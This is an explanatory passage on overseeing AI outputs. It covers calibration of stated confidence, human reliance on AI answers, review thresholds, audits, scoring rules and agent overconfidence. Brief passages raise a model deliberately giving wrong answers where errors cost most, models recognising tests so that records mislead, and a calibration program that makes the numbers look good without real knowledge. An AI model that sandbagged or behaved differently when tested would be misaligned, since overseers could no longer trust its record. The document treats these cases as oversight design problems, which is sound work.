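*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar problem. Participants saw an AI's answers and learned that it had been right about 76% of the time, but their final accuracy was only 49.8%. They would have done far better by copying the AI, if it was as accurate on these questions as before. Adding explanations raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

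*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes measuring how often reviewers approve known machine errors and how often they change correct outputs. It also recommends choosing the threshold on one set of graded cases and testing it on another. If no threshold meets the requirements, the system doesn't qualify for unreviewed use, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The paper is theoretical and reports no such measurements.

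### How people respond to stated confidence

In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, showing reviewers the model's confidence didn't help them find errors. Accuracy was 65.7% without any confidence information and 61.7% with an overall score, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

More detailed displays changed people's behaviour without making them more accurate. When the display coloured individual words by their token probability, participants agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, up from 67.4%. When it gave a confidence for each step of the argument, they checked less, clicking on links for 32% of the questions instead of 56% and searching the web for 25% instead of 34%. The displays used different methods to calculate confidence, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. The researchers calibrated the step-by-step values with a published method, but they didn't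 select answers for the quality of their confidence values, and poor values can't help reviewers much.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated AI if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the truth after each of 50 answers. The AI was right half the time. The table shows how often the participants judged correctly:

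| AI's confidence | First ten answers | Last ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. They had, in effect, learned to correct for its overconfidence. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn to use, and 44% of the people who faced it never did.

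The best possible rule would have been right 97% of the time, so a program that recalibrates from the same feedback could beat these participants. Reviewers at work also rarely get such feedback, since nobody tells them about the errors they miss. It therefore seems better to have a program use the model's stated confidence to choose which answers to review, and to hide it from the reviewers. No experiment described here tested that arrangement.

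### Tasks that suit the rule

The rule works best for large numbers of similar answers with moderate, known costs, such as sorting customer emails, tagging documents or copying figures from routine invoices. Average cost is the right measure for these tasks because no single error matters much. The overseer can get a steady supply of new graded answers by also sending a small random sample of the accepted ones to review.

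The threshold has to separate confidence levels that differ in actual accuracy. Model B's confidence is useful when a review costs between 10% and 70% as much as an error. If reviews cost less than that, the overseer should review everything, and if they cost more, the overseer should accept everything. An overseer can therefore calculate the threshold before building anything, and use graded answers to check whether the model gives enough answers on each side of it. In the small test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have failed this check at a threshold of 80%.

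Reviewers must also be able to recognize an error at a reasonable cost. A clerk can check an invoice total against the scanned page in seconds, but checking a long legal argument may take as long as writing it, so $C$ is high and $h$ may be low.

Fixed values of $C$ and $L$ are a poor fit when losses compound. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* found that the value of weather forecasts is highly sensitive to assumptions about compounding losses. If a model misreads one supplier's invoice format, it may get hundreds of totals wrong in the same way, and the hundredth error may cost more than the first because the supplier has stopped trusting the company. Very rare or grave errors are even harder to handle because they push the threshold so close to 100% that a few hundred graded answers can't show whether answers at any confidence level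 are correct often enough to meet it.

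## How much a verified record can guarantee

Suppose an overseer grades 300 answers that a model marked 99% and finds no errors. If the model were wrong on 1 in 100 such answers, it would still get all 300 right about 5% of the time. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record can't rule out an error rate of nearly 1%.

In general, a model with error rate $r$ gets $n$ independent answers right in a row with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives the upper bound

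$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. The approximation, called the rule of three, divides 3 by the error rate, and it works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Supporting a claim of 99.9% accuracy therefore takes about 3,000 error-free answers, and a claim of 99.99% takes about 30,000. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of three billion test runs.

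Many AI tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines tests that try to provoke harmful output. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of producing none on one test of 313 prompts. The largest test reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a model that produces no harmful output on it could still do so on 0.14% of prompts.

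A model that is right exactly 99.9% of the time would also usually fail to prove it, because it has only a 5% chance of giving 3,000 answers without an error. A model would need to err less than once in 28,000 answers to have a 90% chance. The overseer can allow for an error or two by grading more answers. About 4,700 answers with one error support the same claim, as do about 6,300 with two. These counts include only answers given at the confidence level being checked, and they rise if answers are correlated or the grader makes mistakes.

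Guaranteeing a low error rate takes fewer test answers if a program can check some of the model's answers conclusively. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* applies this idea to software. If a proof covers all but a share $w$ of cases, and the uncovered cases fail at rate $r$, the overall failure rate is $wr$. Suppose a program can confirm 90% of a model's invoice totals by recomputing them. To keep the overall error rate to 0.1%, the other 10% can have an error rate of up to 1%. Showing this takes about 300 answers with no errors from that group, instead of the 3,000 needed without the program.

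### Overconfidence close to 100%

A model that states 99.9% and is right 99% of the time makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies. This adds only $(0.999-0.99)^2 = 0.00008$ to the reliability term. The logarithmic score responds much more strongly:

$$\text{log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\ln v_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-v_i)\bigr].$$

For a model that is right 99% of the time, the two scores are:

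| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| States 99% | 0.00990 | 0.056 |
| States 99.9% | 0.00998 | 0.070 |
| Increase | 0.8% | 25% |

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between two forecasts, while the logarithmic score depends on their relative difference. Near certainty, a tiny absolute difference can be large in relative terms.

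*The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score (0.100) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125), even though 0% means the event is impossible. The paper concludes that nobody should use the Brier score to evaluate forecasts. That seems too strong, because the two forecasts are about equally wrong for someone whose decision depends on whether the probability is above or below roughly 50%. The earthquake paper is more moderate, suggesting the logarithmic score for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

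One wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the logarithmic score infinite, as it did for Model C. An analyst can cap the confidence, but the choice of cap then affects the score considerably. A wrong answer at the cap scores 6.9 if the cap is 99.9% and 4.6 if it is 99%.

Counting errors is a simpler way to check very high stated confidence. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 99.9% confidence, an overseer should expect one error. If the stated confidence were right, the chance of ten or more errors would be less than one in a million. A table of expected and actual errors at the highest confidence levels therefore belongs next to the Brier score.

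### Audits of accepted answers

When an overseer accepts an answer without review, nobody records whether it was right. Complaints are a poor substitute, since people complain only about errors they notice. If the overseer updates the record only from reviewed answers, the record will describe the answers the model was least sure of.

Auditing a random sample of the answers accepted without review makes it possible to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, and the overseer accepts 8,000 without review and sends the other 2,000 to reviewers, who find 800 errors. An auditor then checks a random 2% of the accepted answers, or 160, and finds four errors. Each audited answer represents 50 accepted ones, so the estimate is 200 errors among the 8,000, or 2.5%. Adding the 800 errors found in review gives an estimated 1,000 errors in 10,000 answers, or 10%. Pooling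 the reviewed and audited answers without this weighting would give 804 errors in 2,160, or 37%.

The same weighting works when the audit rate varies. If answer $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of being audited, it gets the weight $1/\pi_i$, and the estimated accuracy at confidence level $k$ is

$$\hat a_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in k} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in k} 1/\pi_i},$$

where the sums run over the audited answers at that level. The level's share of all answers comes from the complete log, so the overseer can put both numbers into Murphy's identity.

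Unequal rates let the auditor check more answers where errors are more likely or more serious, but a single error found in a lightly checked group can then change the estimate a lot. Suppose the auditor checks 1% of the 7,000 answers given with 99% confidence and finds one error in 70, and checks 10% of the 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence and finds nine in 100. The estimate is $100 + 90 = 190$ errors. It would have been 90 with no errors among the 70, and 290 with two. Even the equal-rate audit, with four errors in 160 answers, is consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 6.3%.

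How answers are chosen for audit matters more than the arithmetic. Every accepted answer needs some chance of being audited, because weighting can't correct for a group that the auditor never samples. The auditor should also draw the sample after the model has answered. Evaluators have reported that some recent models can recognize tests, so a record from obvious test questions may not reflect a model's ordinary work.

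Audits are also slow. An overseer who accepts 1,000 answers a day and audits 1% of them needs 30 days to collect 300 audited answers. If all 300 are right, the error rate is probably below 1%, but by then the overseer could have accepted up to 300 wrong answers. If the error rate suddenly rose to 5%, the overseer would find one error every two days on average, and might need a week or more to tell the rise from bad luck.

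### New versions of the model

A verified record describes only the version of the model that produced it. Weather centres face the same problem when they upgrade a forecasting system. They run the new system on dates from past years, using only the observations available at the time, and compare these reforecasts with the weather that followed. This can give the new system years of verified forecasts before anyone relies on it.

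An overseer can keep the graded questions and put them to each new version of the model with the same prompt. The new version may give different answers, so someone has to grade them again. Reference answers make this easier for short factual questions but help less with long reports.

Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version got 900 of 1,000 right and the new one gets 918. If they answered different questions, the gap could easily be due to chance. On the same questions, the overseer can see that the new version corrected 30 errors and introduced 12. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The 12 new errors are worth checking in any case, particularly if the new version stated high confidence in those answers.

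A verified record loses its guarantees if the model was trained on the test questions. Suppose a new version states 99% confidence in every answer, and its training data included half of the test questions with their answers. It gets all of those right and 90% of the others. The test shows 95% accuracy, but the model will be right only 90% of the time on new questions. Developers of AI weather models guard against this by testing on whole years left out of the training data. The user of a commercial language model usually can't check what its developer trained it on.

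Keeping the test questions private, as ConfidenceBench does, helps prevent models from memorizing them, but sending them to a commercial model reveals them to its provider. Questions drawn from last month's work are safer, since a model that finished training earlier can't have seen them. If a model is much less accurate on new questions than on equally difficult old ones, it may have memorized the old ones.

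Reforecasts can show quickly whether a new version is much worse. They don't reduce the number of answers needed for a strong claim, so a claim of 99.9% still requires 3,000 error-free answers from the new version.

### Errors where they do the most harm

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence and gets 990 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated whichever ten are wrong. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose the ten, and all of them give the same Brier score, the same logarithmic score and the same reliability diagram.

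The loss can depend heavily on which answers are wrong. Suppose the answers are 1,000 invoice payments, 900 of $100 and 100 of $10,000, and each error loses the whole amount. Ten errors among the small invoices would cost $1,000, and ten among the large ones would cost $100,000. If the ten errors fell at random, the expected loss would be $10,900.

Errors might follow a pattern for ordinary reasons. Large invoices may have longer, more confusing layouts, or a dishonest supplier may have found a format that the model misreads in the supplier's favour. AI safety researchers worry about a model that gives wrong answers on purpose where they matter most. Calibration can't rule out any of these possibilities.

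Checking the groups separately can reveal the problem. Among the 100 large invoices, 99% confidence implies one error. If ten errors were scattered at random over all 1,000 invoices, the chance that all ten would fall on large invoices is about one in 15 billion. But the overseer has to think of the right group to check, and each group needs enough cases. Even if 100 large invoices contain no errors, the underlying error rate could still be 3%.

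Another common idea is to have a second model check each answer. If each model misses 1% of the errors that matter, the two together would miss only 0.01%, provided their failures are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a known result about systems that fail only if all their parts fail. When those failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the parts separately offers no advantage over testing the whole system. The overseer should therefore test the two models together, on cases where the first model was wrong.

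The surest protection is to limit the possible loss from any unreviewed answer. In the example, someone who reviews all 100 large invoices can lose at most $1,000 to ten errors among the small ones. The cost-loss rule also accounts for the size of the loss, since it raises the acceptance threshold when an error would lose more, but a fixed limit holds even if the stated confidence is wrong.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

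A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* for a forecaster who may pick each forecast partly at random and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Such a forecaster can make the stated probabilities come to match the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of rainy and dry days.

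A forecasting method must use randomness to guarantee calibration. If it gives a definite number each day, an opponent who knows the method and controls the weather can make it rain whenever the number is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and this opponent. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, outline it as follows:

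1. Allow only the forecasts 0, $1/k$, $2/k$ and so on up to 1, and let the forecaster's loss be the reliability term after a fixed number of days.
2. Suppose the opponent has to announce first how likely each sequence of weather is. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over enough days, the expected loss is at most about $1/k$.
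3. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in such a game, with randomization allowed, the forecaster can do equally well without the announcement. So there is one randomized method that keeps the expected loss that low against every sequence.

A forecast that is calibrated overall can still be miscalibrated on subsets of days, and finer tests can detect simple cases of this. If it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall but not on odd or even days separately. If two dry days alternate with two rainy ones, the same forecast is calibrated on both odd and even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains.

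Adding such checks doesn't close the gap in principle. The 2011 survey reports a proof that a single forecasting method can simultaneously pass every check that a computer program could carry out. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* makes the same point about a forecaster who knows the tests in advance. Keeping a test secret doesn't help, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones. The survey's most general result, by Alvaro Sandroni, covers every test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts. If forecasters who know the true probabilities nearly always pass such a test, an ignorant forecaster has a method for nearly always passing it too.

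These results concern what is possible in principle, and some of the methods would be too slow to use. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method does efficiently on an ordinary computer. The 1998 method needs the outcome of each forecast, so a language model that is never told whether its answers were right can't follow it, but a program that adjusts the model's confidence after every graded answer could. If such a program produces the final numbers, their good calibration is not evidence that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

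Resolution is much harder to fake than calibration. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) recommends judging experts by the Brier score for this reason. If rain were a fair coin toss every day, no method could have an expected score below 0.25.

A simple form of recalibration provably works without any assumption about the weather. It replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original reliability term, even if an opponent picks the weather. An overseer can do the same with a model's confidence, but the guarantee requires a grade for every answer, and unreviewed answers don't have one.

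A model that knew all the answers could answer some questions wrong on purpose and still get perfect resolution by stating 0% confidence in those answers, as with the nonsense answers described earlier. Readers therefore have to consider accuracy alongside resolution. Good resolution for the whole set also does not identify which high-confidence answers are wrong.

### Scores that reward hedging or guessing

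Proper scores give a forecaster no reason to hedge, but some of the most popular measures of language models' confidence are not proper.

A model can get a lower expected calibration error (ECE) by misreporting its confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half with a true 90% chance of being right and half with a true 30% chance. If it honestly reports 0.9 and 0.3, its ECE will average about 0.04, entirely from random variation. If it reports 0.6 for every answer, its ECE will average about 0.03, because random errors average out better in one large group than in two small ones. A developer who picks the model with the lowest ECE may therefore choose one whose stated confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right.

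Even the skill score isn't quite proper when the base rate comes from the same answers, as Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. The effect is small and disappears in large samples. For 20 answers that each have a 90% chance of being right, the best constant forecast is about 91% instead of 90%, excluding sets without errors, for which the score is undefined.

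Right-or-wrong grading has a much larger effect. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined many questions and made far fewer errors.

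They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models. Each model answered each of 4,326 questions twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

Their remedy is for the question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini under such rules. Stating the penalty may not be enough for every model, though, because the models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested rarely declined to answer.

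A model's guesses do less damage when the user has a separate confidence number, because an answer marked 10% goes to a reviewer whether or not the model should have declined to answer. However, training that rewards confident guesses could also raise that number.

Kalai and colleagues also use "calibrated" to describe a base model whose probabilities match its training text. They argue that such a model will invent facts. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A reliable assistant should therefore depart from those probabilities, for example by declining to answer. It can do this and still be right nine times in ten when it states 90% confidence.

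### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by searching files, editing code and running tests. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of success, the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{50} = 0.605 .$$

To reach 99% for the whole task, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time.

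Multiplying the success rates of single steps assumes that the steps are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose 99% of steps succeed and each task takes 50 steps. If the failures all fall in the same few tasks, up to 99% of tasks succeed, but if no task has more than one failure, only 50% do. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which makes the multiplied figure too pessimistic. Because a record of single steps is compatible with such a wide range of task success rates, it is better to grade whole tasks. By the rule of three, 300 tasks without a failure support a claim of at least 99% success, with about 95% confidence.

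*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) objects to step-by-step calibration for the same reason and compares ways of combining the steps' confidences into one number for the task. For ReAct, a standard agent design, the ECE was 0.306 using the last step's confidence, 0.286 using the average across steps and 0.255 using the lowest confidence of any step. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates confidence from the token probabilities of the whole attempt instead of the last action alone. An agent may assign high confidence to its final step because it has lost track of an earlier error or never detected it.

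Agents are poor judges of their own finished work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read the finished code changes, without running any tests, and estimated the chance that they were correct. The flat scores in the table are calculated from the success rates:

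| | Tasks solved | Average estimate | Brier | Flat score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

All three did far worse than a flat forecast. Recalibration would remove most of the excess error, but their AUROCs are so close to 0.5 that the recalibrated forecasts would be little more informative than the base rate.

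Asking the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced its overconfidence. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working, while the bug-hunting reviewer correctly noticed that later code would drop the new field and gave the change 25%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad work, which recalibration could have achieved without the bug search. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad work and AUROC rose to 0.57 and 0.64, though with 100 tasks this could be luck.

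Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer, but the differences could also be chance. Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction before the work for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

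*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested also overestimated its success on easier work, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. Developers have since released much stronger models than those in either study. These models solve more tasks, which by itself narrows the gap between a high estimate and the success rate, but their AUROC could be as low as before.

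Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. The reward was 1 minus the squared error between that probability and the eventual outcome. In simulated household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the success rate did not drop. On recorded attempts in three environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

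Part of that gain is possible without any insight into the task. A predictor that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86 and matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After adjustment for step count and output length, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained confidence was near chance.

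Hathidara also found that the trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such confidence can help an overseer decide which tasks to delegate, but it gives only weak warning that an attempt already under way is going badly.
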